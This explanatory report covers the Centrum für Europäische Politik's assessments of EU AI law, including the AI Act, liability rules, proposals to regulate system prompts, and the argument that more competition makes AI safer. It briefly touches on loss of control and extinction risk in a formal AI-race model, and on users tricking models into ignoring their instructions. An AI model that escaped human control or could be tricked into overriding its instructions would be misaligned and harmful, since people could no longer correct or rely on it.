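# The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) on regulating artificial intelligence

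## What cep is and what ordoliberals want from economic rules

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), in English the Centre for European Policy, is a German think tank that publishes assessments of draft EU laws while lawmakers can still change them. It has offices in Freiburg and Berlin and belongs to a non-profit foundation, the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik. It is separate from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. cep's researchers have followed the EU's plans for artificial intelligence since 2018. They judge those plans by the standards of ordoliberalism, a school of economic thought from Freiburg whose members want the state to write and enforce the rules of the market and leave the results to the people trading in it.

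The regional authority in Stuttgart recognised the foundation as a legal entity in June 2005, according to Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's annual report, *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*. cep itself followed in 2006, according to *Centrum für Europäische Politik*, its entry in the outside directory On Think Tanks. Lüder Gerken, who directed cep until 2021 and chaired the foundation for many years, had earlier led the Walter Eucken Institut in Freiburg, according to cep's *Board of Foundation* page. Eucken was the leading economist of the ordoliberal school, so cep's link to that tradition is personal as well as intellectual. Henning Vöpel, previously head of the Hamburg Institute of International Economics, has been director since October 2021, by cep's account.

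According to its October 2020 profile, cep had 24 staff, half economists and half lawyers, and two sister institutes, founded in Paris in 2019 and Rome in 2020 (cep, 2020). In August 2026, cep opened a Nordic hub in Helsinki. The hub works on digitalisation, AI and economic security, and cep also wants it to promote ordoliberalism in Scandinavia and the Baltic states.

The 2020 profile listed "Minimising regulation and bureaucracy in the EU" among cep's aims. The current mission page omits that phrase and puts European sovereignty and competitiveness first, followed by innovation, fair competition and individual freedom. This may be a change of emphasis, since cep still names the free market economy as the basis of its work. But cep has since replaced the 2020 profile, so it is an outdated source for the claim that cep opposes regulation as such.

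Donations pay for nearly all of this. In 2025 the foundation took in about €1.66 million, of which €1.47 million came from donors, and it spent €1.45 million, four-fifths of that on staff. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists no public grants above €10,000 and no named donors. According to IWW's *Verschärfung des Lobbyregistergesetzes*, a guide to the register's rules, an organisation must name any donor who gives both more than €10,000 a year and more than a tenth of its total donations. If the filing is complete, no single donor gave more than about €147,000 in 2025. That rules out a dominant sponsor, but several companies with a stake in digital law could still have given €100,000 each.

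In its fundraising appeal, *Your support for our work*, cep argues that donations "small and large" keep it independent of individuals and interest groups. Outsiders can't check this, because the published figures all come from the foundation and don't include donors' names. The foundation reports very little lobbying: a quarter of one full-time post, at most €10,000 a year, and a single bill, on offshore wind and power grids. cep's trustees in 2020 included Leszek Balcerowicz, who had steered Poland's market reforms, and Günther Oettinger, a former EU commissioner for the digital economy. Their presence gives a fair idea of cep's connections but doesn't prove anything about any particular paper.

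Anselm Küsters is the central figure in cep's work on AI. He heads the division for digitalisation and AI and is scientific director of the Helsinki hub. cep lists a paper by him on AI as a systemic risk, dated December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2025 he gave a talk in Freiburg, at a conference of the Walter Eucken Institut and the university, about the damage that language models may do to markets and democratic politics, and about possible ordoliberal remedies. According to cep's *Digitalisation & New Technologies* page, his department looks at how to protect "fair competition and human dignity" in the digital age, a question that goes beyond economics. Matthias Kullas and Philipp Eckhardt have also written on AI for cep, but they cover a wider range of subjects. In 2025 Kullas gave talks on the EU budget and on Bulgaria's adoption of the euro, and Eckhardt on pensions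 and on cutting bureaucracy in finance. Vöpel writes about AI as an economist and as the head of cep.

### Whose opinion is a cep paper?

cep publishes in several formats, most of which cep's *Publications Archive* defines. A cepPolicyBrief is a concise review of one EU proposal, with an executive summary. A cepStudy examines a proposal at length. A cepAdhoc is a sharp comment on a current issue, and a cepInput is a looser contribution to a policy debate. Shorter news pieces appear as cepNews.

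cep also gives EU proposals a traffic light. Under cep's *Our traffic lights system*, red, yellow and green accompany a scale of five verdicts. At one end is a proposal that lawmakers can adopt as it stands, at the other one that they should not adopt in any case. The three verdicts in between are all conditional: they run from approval with the changes that cep describes, through a demand for revision, to a judgement that the plan is "very questionable" and tolerable only with those changes. So the question whether cep was for or against a law often has no useful answer. The changes it asked for matter more.

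cep's papers name their authors, and a researcher's argument is not always cep's position. cep's own summaries do not distinguish the two consistently. In one, on data centres, "The cep is calling for" binding deadlines for planning permission; in another, on Sweden's 2026 election, the argument is attributed to Küsters and a colleague, Astrid Arnheim Bonnier. cep does say in its policy on AI tools that conclusions remain the "sole responsibility" of the human authors, but this is meant to stop them from blaming the software and does not seem to be a general disclaimer. A traffic-light verdict on a draft law can reasonably be read as cep's own. For a cepInput by one researcher, it is safer to credit the researcher, even where the website summary attributes the claim to cep.

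### Ordoliberalism and the problem of power

Ordoliberalism developed at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s around Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm. Cartels were widespread in Germany at the time. In 1897 the country's highest court had upheld an agreement among Saxon wood-pulp makers not to undercut one another, treating it as a contract like any other. Böhm had worked on cartels in the economics ministry before becoming a scholar, and he and Eucken concluded that a free market can abolish itself if freedom of contract includes the freedom to agree not to compete. Firms then gain power over customers, workers and rivals that resembles a government's, and they can use it to win favours from the actual government. Eucken and Böhm lived under the Nazi state and feared public power at least as much as private power. They valued competition partly because it yields cheap goods, but also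 because it breaks up both kinds of power.

To decide what the state should do about this, the foundation still starts its economic analysis by asking whether a measure only changes the conditions under which markets work or brings about a particular result by intervening at an official's discretion. The first is *Ordnungspolitik*, the policy of setting a framework, which gave the foundation its name. For example, a law that makes every seller of hiring software pay for the damage its product causes is a rule, and nobody knows in advance which sellers will do well under it. The state is steering the market if a ministry instead chooses the company that may sell hiring software, or pays one to become Europe's champion.

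Ordoliberals distrust steering largely regardless of how capable officials are. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.’s artificial intelligence act*, sets out Eucken's argument that steering proceeds case by case, which gives officials discretion and makes lobbying worthwhile. Interest groups then obtain privileges at the expense of the rest of the public, often behind closed doors. The intervention therefore increases private power, which it may have been meant to prevent. Firms also can no longer predict what the state will do next.

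Eucken turned this into a set of principles for a competitive economy. Stable money and private property are among them, but four others matter most for AI:

- **Open markets.** Neither the state nor an established firm may shut newcomers out.
- **Freedom of contract.** People may make what agreements they like, except agreements that remove competition. The wood-pulp cartel fails here.
- **Liability.** Whoever takes a decision and gains from it must also bear its risks. A company that can pass the damage on to others will take too many chances, and it will look more efficient than a careful rival while doing so.
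- **Constancy of policy.** Investments pay off over years, so rules should change seldom. Frequent amendment has a cost even when each amendment is an improvement.

Eucken thought these principles work only together. Private property without open markets, for example, protects monopolists. He added a second group of principles for problems that remain even under a good framework. These allow the state to curb market power, correct harm to third parties and redistribute income.

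Ordoliberals want the state to act against market power, whereas believers in laissez-faire leave contracts and mergers alone and trust that rivals will eventually appear. Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office with the power to break up firms and, where a monopoly was unavoidable, to make its owner behave as if it had competitors. An ordoliberal who would split up a company may still object strongly to detailed regulation, such as a law that tells the same company how to document its products, particularly if small rivals find the paperwork harder to bear. cep's more recent work on the market power of AI companies draws on the ordoliberal concern with monopoly.

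To make a monopolist charge the price that competition would have produced, an official has to know that price, which requires the case-by-case judgement that ordoliberals distrust. Friedrich August von Hayek, who taught in Freiburg in the 1960s, objected that nobody can know the results of competition before it has taken place. The foundation names both Eucken and Hayek as its authorities. When its researchers consider a powerful company, they can therefore follow Eucken and support action against it, or follow Hayek and doubt that officials know enough to act well.

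The foundation's stated test for direct intervention is narrower than either man's philosophy. The market must fail to reach an efficient result, and the measure must raise efficiency. Under this test, a company with great power over its customers might escape intervention if it were efficient enough, though Eucken would still have worried about it. The foundation also asks whether the EU treaties give the Union the power to act, whether the member states could achieve the aim well enough by themselves (the principle of subsidiarity), and whether the measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate. These legal tests explain why cep can share the aim of an EU law and still reject how the Commission wants to pursue it.

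### The AI Act in outline

The law cep has discussed most is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The lawyers Samman and De Vanssay (2024) explain in *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* that the Act's duties rise with the risk of a system's use. The Act bans some uses outright, including social scoring, manipulation by subliminal techniques, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, software that infers emotions at work or in schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, consists of safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as cars and medical devices, and systems on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, essential services, policing and border control. A provider can avoid this category by showing that its system performs only a narrow procedural or similarly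 minor task. Otherwise it must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Before sale, the provider or an outside body such as a TÜV must check that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must not pass for people, and to deepfakes and other generated content, which must be labelled or detectable.

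The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also supply technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce the bans and the high-risk rules. Fines for a banned use can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for most other breaches can reach €15 million or 3%. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from early 2025, the duties for general-purpose models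 from the middle of that year and the main high-risk duties from mid-2026. The AI omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones some of these duties and simplifies others.

Much of the Act fits Ordnungspolitik. The rules are general, lawmakers set them in advance, they bind foreign and European suppliers alike, and no official decides which company should win. Other parts give the Commission a good deal of discretion. It can amend the list of high-risk uses and classify a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than computing power. The Act also singles out one technology, whereas Eucken's preference for general rules would suggest a law against the harm, whatever tool caused it.

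Ordoliberals can weigh these features very differently. Wörsdörfer assessed the draft from a revised ordoliberal standpoint and welcomed the step from voluntary ethics codes to binding law, but he found the text too weak. He thought it put business and innovation ahead of human rights and regulated too little outside the high-risk category. cep, working from the same tradition, called the Commission's proposal largely positive, and much of its criticism concerned the breadth of the definition and the size of the fines.

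## 2018–2025: how cep judged the EU's rules for AI

cep did not always want a binding law on AI. cep's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019), a brief on the legal side of the Commission's 2018 strategy, welcomed the aim of building trust but found the demand for "transparent" AI too vague. That summer cep's *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared two new sets of voluntary guidelines and warned against making them binding, because Europe would then fail to catch up with the United States and China. A month later cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019) called the EU's set "a useful first step" that needed concrete examples.

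In January 2020 a draft of the Commission's White Paper leaked, setting out options for legislation. In *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, Gasparotti and Harta (2020) saw an advantage in amending the existing safety and liability laws, since this would close the gaps without special obligations for AI. They were uneasy about a separate category of "high-risk" AI because, if the category was vague, firms would play down the risks of their products to stay out of it.

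By June 2020 cep had accepted a separate category for high-risk AI. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) judged the published plan appropriate on the whole, largely for reasons of cost. An American start-up can grow at home first and meet strict EU rules only when it enters the European market, whereas a European one has to pay for compliance from the beginning. Confining the strict duties to dangerous uses limits that disadvantage. They also wanted human oversight to depend on the risk. Software that could kill someone should not act without human approval, while for other systems a later review might be enough. cep probably changed its mind because the risk-based approach spared most AI the burden it had feared in 2019.

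### The case against parts of the draft

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That December, the lawyer Lukas Harta and the economist Matthias Kullas published cep's main assessment, *Europäisches Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*. Their most basic objection was that the draft was not technology-neutral, and they used social scoring as an example. The draft forbade public authorities to use AI to rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or characteristics if the rating led to unjustified disadvantages.

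Harta and Kullas saw no reason to ban a practice only when it uses AI. If a town council deducts points from residents for late library books and refuses nursery places to families with low scores, a family loses its place whether a learning algorithm calculated the score or a clerk added it up on index cards. They also objected on economic grounds that a law burdening only AI favours established technologies, since a firm may choose an older tool simply because the law does not cover it.

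cep's own alternative is not quite technology-neutral. It would forbid machines to take decisions that seriously affect someone's rights if no human can correct them, for instance because the logic is too complex to check. This rule would not cover a clerk working with index cards. It targets opacity, and some technologies are much more opaque than others. In its White Paper, the Commission had given a further reason for singling out AI: bias in an AI system could have larger effects than bias in human decisions, because the social controls on human behaviour are missing. Technology neutrality is convincing for social scoring, where the wrong lies in what a council does with the score, but much less convincing where the technology itself makes the harm hard to find.

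Harta and Kullas also objected to the definition of AI, which covered machine learning but also logic-based methods, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation. They argued that this included software that firms had used for years and that nobody would call intelligent. They wanted the definition to depend on whether a system learns and decides autonomously. This is in tension with their first objection. As long as the ban on scoring applies only to AI, a narrower definition lets through more scoring schemes, such as points tables with fixed rules, which don't learn.

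Providers of high-risk systems also had to guarantee that their data sets were complete and free of errors. The two argued that no one can do this, because a company that keeps hiring people, for example, never has complete personnel data. The draft nevertheless set its highest fines for bad data as well as for banned uses, at up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a firm with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum was €60 million, compared with €40 million (4%) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

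Harta and Kullas agreed that fines must deter large corporations, but saw no reason to set them 50% higher than the GDPR does. They feared that small firms would stay out of AI because the law contained many terms that courts had not yet interpreted. Their fear was reasonable, since a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €30 million, three times its annual sales. An authority was unlikely to go that far, but a founder deciding whether to enter the market could not be sure.

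### Where cep wanted more protection

In public, cep led with the opposite complaint, that the rules left gaps in protection. *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, the English summary by Kullas and Harta (2021), called the strict duties for high-risk systems "right and important" and criticised only those gaps.

One gap in the draft was that it let most providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses certify their own systems. Harta and Kullas wanted independent outsiders to certify them in every case, because a provider might check its own system superficially. This would have raised costs for the start-ups that cep had worried about in 2020, but Harta and Kullas did not estimate the increase.

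cep also wanted to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies, since social media and cloud firms hold enough data to rate people. Under its proposal, companies could still score people who had given effective consent after being clearly informed, but a line hidden in the terms and conditions would not count as clear information. It should also not be possible to get round the ban by using a score that somebody else had produced.

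The draft required little more than a notice for software that uses biometric data to read people's emotions or sort them by ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation. Harta and Kullas considered such software a grave intrusion into private life. They asked for a closed list of permitted purposes and, even for those, rigorous proof that the software worked, because they doubted that anyone can read political views from a face. They also argued that it makes no real difference to a passer-by whether a police camera system identifies her at once or 24 hours later, so the rules should depend on the reason for the identification and its duration. They would accept searching the footage of a recorded crime, but not continuous identification without such an event.

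Most of these demands come from the legal part of the analysis, which tests the draft against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, while most of the complaints about unworkable duties come from the economic part. Harta and Kullas never weighed the two against each other. Where they saw a serious intrusion into a right, they asked for a limit without considering its economic effects. That was a change from February 2020, when Gasparotti and Harta had warned that a complete ban on facial recognition might hamper the technology's development in Europe.

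### What the final Act took up

Negotiations lasted until 2024. In *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, Friedl and Gil Gasiola (2024) recall fears that Germany, France and Italy would stop the law at the last moment. The table compares cep's main demands with the text the EU adopted that year.

| What cep asked for in 2021 | What the 2024 Act provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral rules | The Act covers AI systems only | No |
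| A narrower definition of AI | A system must infer how to produce its output; software that only executes rules written by people falls outside | Largely |
| No guarantee of perfect data | Data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | Yes |
| Lower fines | Higher for banned uses, lower for most other breaches | In part |
| A clearer ban on "subliminal" influence | The harm must be significant, but the ban now also covers deceptive techniques | In part |
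| Lighter rules for systems that stop learning after sale | Largely the same rules for both kinds | No |
| Source code for authorities only as a last resort | Authorities must first exhaust other tests, or show that these are insufficient | Yes |
| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | Most providers on the list of sensitive uses assess themselves | No |
| A ban on private social scoring without consent | The ban covers private firms, and consent does not lift it | Yes, and more |
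| Closed lists of purposes for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Bans on certain purposes; high-risk duties for most others | In part |
| Limits on delayed biometric identification | Police need authorisation and a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person | Largely |

Compared with the draft, the maximum fine rose for banned uses and fell for bad data. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion now risks €70 million for a banned use and €30 million for bad data, the latter being half the earlier figure and less than under the GDPR. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two ceilings applies, so a firm with €10 million in sales faces at most €700,000. This addresses most of cep's concern about small companies.

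The EU was stricter than cep on social scoring, although it bans the practice only where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal as a high-risk use. For emotion recognition, cep wanted to ban every use that was not on a list of permitted ones, whereas the Act bans it only at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A shop may therefore use a system that reads its customers' moods if the system meets the high-risk duties, while under cep's proposal that use would have had to be on the list.

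Cep's clearest defeat was on self-assessment. The *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the digital society, still calls for independent audits of high-risk systems. Many other organisations had pressed for changes similar to those cep wanted, so the demands that succeeded are weak evidence of cep's own influence.

### Does ordoliberalism lead to these verdicts?

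Manuel Wörsdörfer, who teaches business ethics at the University of Maine, also judged the draft by Eucken's principles. In *The E.U.'s artificial intelligence act* he agrees with cep that providers should not certify their own high-risk systems, and he wants an independent agency with investigative powers to handle oversight. He also wants a stronger European AI Board, the committee of national authorities. cep had asked that the Board be able to act on its own initiative and that national authorities have to follow its recommendations or explain why they did not. Under the final Act, the Board can act on its own initiative, but national authorities do not have to explain why they depart from its recommendations.

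Harta and Kullas welcomed limiting strict duties to specific uses in eight areas, because this makes AI cheaper everywhere else, but Wörsdörfer considers the limit a flaw. He also makes three demands that are absent from cep's analysis: a right for workers to object to particular AI tools, energy requirements for providers, and far more staff for the national authorities than the 25 posts the draft foresaw. The final Act does require employers to tell employees before using a high-risk system at work.

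Eucken's principle that policy should correct harm to third parties supports Wörsdörfer's energy rules, and his principle of open markets supports cep's concern for small firms. The principles don't determine which of them should weigh more. Both ordoliberal assessments favor outside audits, but so does the Weizenbaum Institute, so the idea is hardly distinctive to ordoliberalism.

Eucken might have disliked one of cep's verdicts. Harta and Kullas accepted the Commission's power to add new high-risk uses on its own, because the draft set criteria for doing so and ordinary legislation might be too slow for AI. Ordoliberalism seems to explain what cep looks for in a law, such as barriers to newcomers and equal rules for foreign suppliers, better than it explains what cep concludes.

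### Who pays when AI does damage?

Eucken's liability principle is the tradition's clearest instruction, but AI makes it hard to apply. A recruitment program might reject a job applicant because its maker trained it on skewed data. She may not know whether the maker or the employer is at fault, and she cannot see inside the program to prove that the data caused her rejection.

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. Under it, a court could order firms to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before the applicant sued. If she proved that the maker had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the system's output had harmed her, the court could presume that the breach had caused the output. The maker could rebut this presumption.

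In *AI Liability*, Kullas and Harta (2024) approved of the presumption because AI is complex and opaque. As evidence, they cited a Stanford University index in which the most transparent large model scored 54 out of 100. They also expected that making claims easier would lead firms to take their duties under the AI Act more seriously. The presumption was a special rule for one technology, a kind of rule they had opposed in 2021. The two positions are compatible if technology neutrality allows an exception where a technology creates the problem, but cep's earlier criticism of the AI Act had not stated that exception.

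The brief's economic part suggested extending the disclosure obligation to all AI systems, since victims of ordinary ones have the same trouble getting evidence. But its legal part called disclosure before a lawsuit a disproportionate intrusion into national law and warned that firms could use it to spy on competitors. Kullas and Harta also objected that only the defendant had to disclose anything, and doubted that the EU had the power to pass such rules at all.

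The directive exempted AI that only informs a human decision. Kullas and Harta thought this was partly right because people should remain responsible for what they decide, but they also thought people trust software too much. The European Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Kullas and Harta argued that, by the same reasoning, a provider could not escape liability by telling its customers to treat the output as information only.

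The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. The EU had already adopted a companion law on product liability in 2024. Mazzone and Harta had welcomed the planned reform in 2023. It holds software makers liable for defects, including those that an update introduces, whether or not they were at fault, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Courts can order claimants as well as defendants to disclose evidence, a balance that cep had found lacking in the withdrawn directive. But the law covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the rejected applicant cannot claim under it and has to rely on national and anti-discrimination law. cep called for clearer liability rules again in 2026.

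### Adapting the rules, and the risks of connection

Anselm Küsters shifted the emphasis from the text of laws to how the EU makes them. In *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It*, Küsters (2024) accused the Commission of being over-cautious and neglecting useful applications in health, education and transport. He wanted public authorities to use AI, and lawmakers to replace detailed, static rules with ones that they test and revise. He also proposed requiring open source in public procurement to lower costs and reduce dependence on a few suppliers.

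Some of this is hard to reconcile with the principles that cep applied in 2021. Constantly revising rules conflicts with Eucken's principle of constancy in policy, though Küsters could reply that a detailed rule about AI will be out of date in a year anyway. An open-source requirement favours one way of making software over another, whereas EU procurement law, as Küsters himself notes, has so far rested mainly on equal treatment. The procurement directives of 2014 do not require open source, but the Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to adopt AI and to consider open-source products in particular.

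cep then took part in the rule-making. The AI Act left many duties for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply, and cep joined the working group on the classification of risks. Küsters (2024), in *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe*, called the first draft a solid basis. He asked for simpler guidelines, lighter reporting for open-source developers and assessment over a model's whole life, including data on how people actually use it. He also wanted the code to prevent bias in the information that models give, and to take account of cascading and spillover effects.

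Küsters uses "cascades" to mean errors that spread from one place to others because many important institutions depend on the same models, a risk that has concerned him since 2022. The AI Act's computing threshold does not measure this risk, since it identifies models that may be dangerous because they are capable. A mediocre model could be a systemic risk in Küsters's sense if enough banks and ministries used it.

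The final code of July 2025 included part of what he wanted. It requires assessment throughout a model's life and mentions cascading effects as a characteristic that can make a risk systemic. But the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess are mostly about capability: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also lacks a general rule against biased information.

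### Regulating the instructions inside AI systems

In September 2024, cep's *In Search of “Laws of Robotics”* (Küsters and Wörsdörfer, 2024) proposed that the EU regulate system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's question. Users seldom see these prompts, even though they contain political choices. A leaked prompt for OpenAI's image generator, for example, instructed it to refuse pictures of politicians and to vary the ethnicity and gender of the people it drew.

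Küsters and Wörsdörfer compared a system prompt to the rules of the game in an ordoliberal economy, because it limits what the system may do without determining each answer. They preferred it to evaluations, which in their view find problems only afterwards, and to technical standards, which private bodies write largely out of public sight. The objection to standards comes from the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who doubt in their chapter *The European Union’s AI Act* that the law's design will protect people effectively. Küsters and Wörsdörfer drafted nine model instructions, on matters from human dignity to energy use, and wanted citizens' assemblies to help settle the wording.

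They concede that models sometimes ignore their instructions, particularly when users try to trick them, and that an authoritarian government could use similar techniques for censorship. One of their draft prompts instructs the system to ensure diverse and representative data, but a prompt cannot change the data on which a developer has already trained the model. Another instructs it to save conversations for oversight bodies, which depends on the software around the model and is hard to reconcile with a third instruction to avoid storing personal data. The contrast with evaluations is also weak, because developers can evaluate a model before release, and without a test no regulator would know whether a prescribed prompt had any effect.

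It is also doubtful whether this is Ordnungspolitik. A government that dictates sentences inside a product comes close to the detailed intervention that ordoliberals distrust, and the rule would make sense for only one kind of technology. The paper tries to address the first objection by proposing general wording. The EU has not prescribed any such text, and developers still write their own. The Code of Practice did adopt the milder half of the idea, transparency, by requiring signatories with the most capable models to include the system prompt in their reports to the AI Office.

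## 2024–2026: competition as a safety measure, and the limits of digital sovereignty

From 2024 cep's researchers also examined AI as a market. They came to see the small number of leading companies as a danger in itself, which the EU should tackle with competition law as well as the AI Act. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so cep also turned to digital sovereignty, the ability to choose, switch and, where necessary, build digital technology without depending on a foreign supplier or government.

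### Would more rivals make AI safer?

In *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("Fewer AI risks through more competition"), Küsters and Vöpel (2024) argue that the economics of AI favour a handful of companies. Training a leading model is very expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so the cost per user falls as a company grows. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Each company hopes to win nearly the whole market, and they focus more on beating each other than on what customers want and release products too early. Küsters and Vöpel call this a rat race. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that soon behaved bizarrely. Google rushed out its chatbot Bard, which made a factual error in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

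If customers had a real choice and knew enough to use it, a careful supplier would have a reason to demonstrate its care, for example by letting outsiders test its model, and could charge for safety as for any other feature. A regulator who wants the same result has to check every company, at great expense, under rules that may soon be out of date. Küsters and Vöpel therefore consider regulation second best, although they still wanted the AI Act in force quickly. They also suspect that large AI companies expect the state to step in if something goes badly wrong, which would let the companies keep the profits and leave others with the risk. They propose tougher competition policy, clearer liability, European computing centres and international agreements on open-source standards, so that outsiders can inspect models and small firms can build on them.

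Küsters and Vöpel apply this even to the danger that AI might wipe out or subjugate humanity. They think the risk is lower with one monopolist or many small rivals, and higher with a few large ones. This inverted-U curve comes from research on innovation, which suggests that companies innovate most at intermediate levels of competition. They have no data on catastrophes, so this is only an analogy. The analogy also creates a problem for them, because if an authority turned three leading companies into six, the market would still be in the middle of the curve, possibly at a more dangerous point.

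cep was not alone in connecting market power with safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), a submission to the European Commission from a group that works on catastrophic risks, also warns that Big Tech's dominance could make systemic risks worse.

A formal model of an AI race mostly supports the opposite conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much worse it considers a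 rival's success than its own. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster of ε, but only in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

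*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage from cutting a corner stays the same.

More teams also mean more danger if everyone knows everyone's capability, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and leads are shorter when there are more teams. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% when μ = 6. When μ is that high, skill matters much more than skimping on safety, so only weak teams skimp, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

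To answer this model, cep would have to show that AI companies differ from these teams, which have no customers and compete for a single prize. Several companies would have to be able to prosper at once, buyers would have to recognise an unsafe model before it does harm, and the harm would have to fall on people who can switch supplier or sue. These conditions could plausibly hold when a bank's chatbot gives bad advice. But buying a safer chatbot would not protect anyone from an engineered pandemic, and no company could compensate the victims. Küsters and Vöpel have a fairly good argument about defective products and about the risk that one faulty model misleads many banks at once, but their argument about human extinction is weak.

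Open-source agreements could increase or reduce safety risks. They help rivals catch up with the leader, but Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technology because it may reduce hostility between teams.

Küsters and Vöpel accept the race argument for governments. A state with its own AI champions will hesitate to restrain them while other states don't restrain theirs, so lax rules abroad lead to lax rules at home, and everybody may end up worse off. They conclude that governments have to coordinate. Companies can face the same problem, and adding more companies does not solve it.

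### What cep got wrong about the market, and what it got right

In March 2024, *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Küsters and Kullas, 2024) examined each layer of the industry, from training data and computing power to the models and the services built on them, to identify where competition was most at risk. In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas (2026) revisited their forecasts in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*.

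Their biggest mistake was to call AI models a "winner-takes-most" market in which start-ups would find it very hard to compete. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the rankings at the time, but no such winner has emerged so far. By 2025 Claude, made by OpenAI's American rival Anthropic, had 42% of the market for AI coding tools, twice OpenAI's share. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive model for a reported $5.6 million and published its weights (the trained parameters), so that anyone could download and run it. But customers don't switch as readily as this might suggest. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, closed models had 80% of the usage although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world market, so this is only weak evidence.

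The fears about training data have partly come true. AI companies have signed many exclusive or expensive licences with publishers, but artificial training data has made these licences less important. The risk has grown in services. OpenAI now lets other companies offer their apps inside ChatGPT, much as Google and Apple do on phones, and a firm that builds its sales or accounting around one company's AI agents will find it costly to leave.

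Küsters and Kullas worried most about computing power in 2024, and they still do. They put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 80% and 92%. A rival with an equally good chip would still have to persuade programmers to give up CUDA, the Nvidia software for which they have written years of code. Companies that can't buy chips can rent them, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of the world's cloud market. Electricity has since become a second obstacle, because the largest planned data centres need a gigawatt or more and only very rich companies can secure that much power.

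There is some relief, particularly from Google's own chips and smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. But this mainly helps companies that are content with older levels of performance. Companies that want to build the next leading model can use the same efficiency gains, but they still need more chips than their rivals.

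Küsters and Kullas want the EU's competition authority to act much faster. In-depth merger investigations took more than 22 months on average in 2024, long enough for an AI market to change completely. They suggest largely automated monthly market reviews and a fast track for examining partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI.

Küsters and Kullas also take up Hayek's doubt that officials know enough to intervene well, which carries more weight if newcomers keep overtaking the leaders. They reply that competition between models depends on access to chips, power and data, which is becoming more concentrated. That is a good reason to start with computing power. But their own forecast was mistaken, and an authority that had relied on it to intervene among model makers in 2024 would have been wrong too, which lends Hayek some support. They also did not ask whether the new competition had made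 companies more careful, as Küsters and Vöpel's argument suggests it should have.

### One company shaping what people buy and believe

Competition law usually focuses on whether a powerful company can raise prices or keep rivals out. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Küsters (2025) argues that this focus misses part of the harm chatbots can do. A search engine shows a list of links, but a chatbot finds the information, selects from it and puts it into words, usually as a single answer. If many people rely on one chatbot, its owner can influence both what they buy and how they vote.

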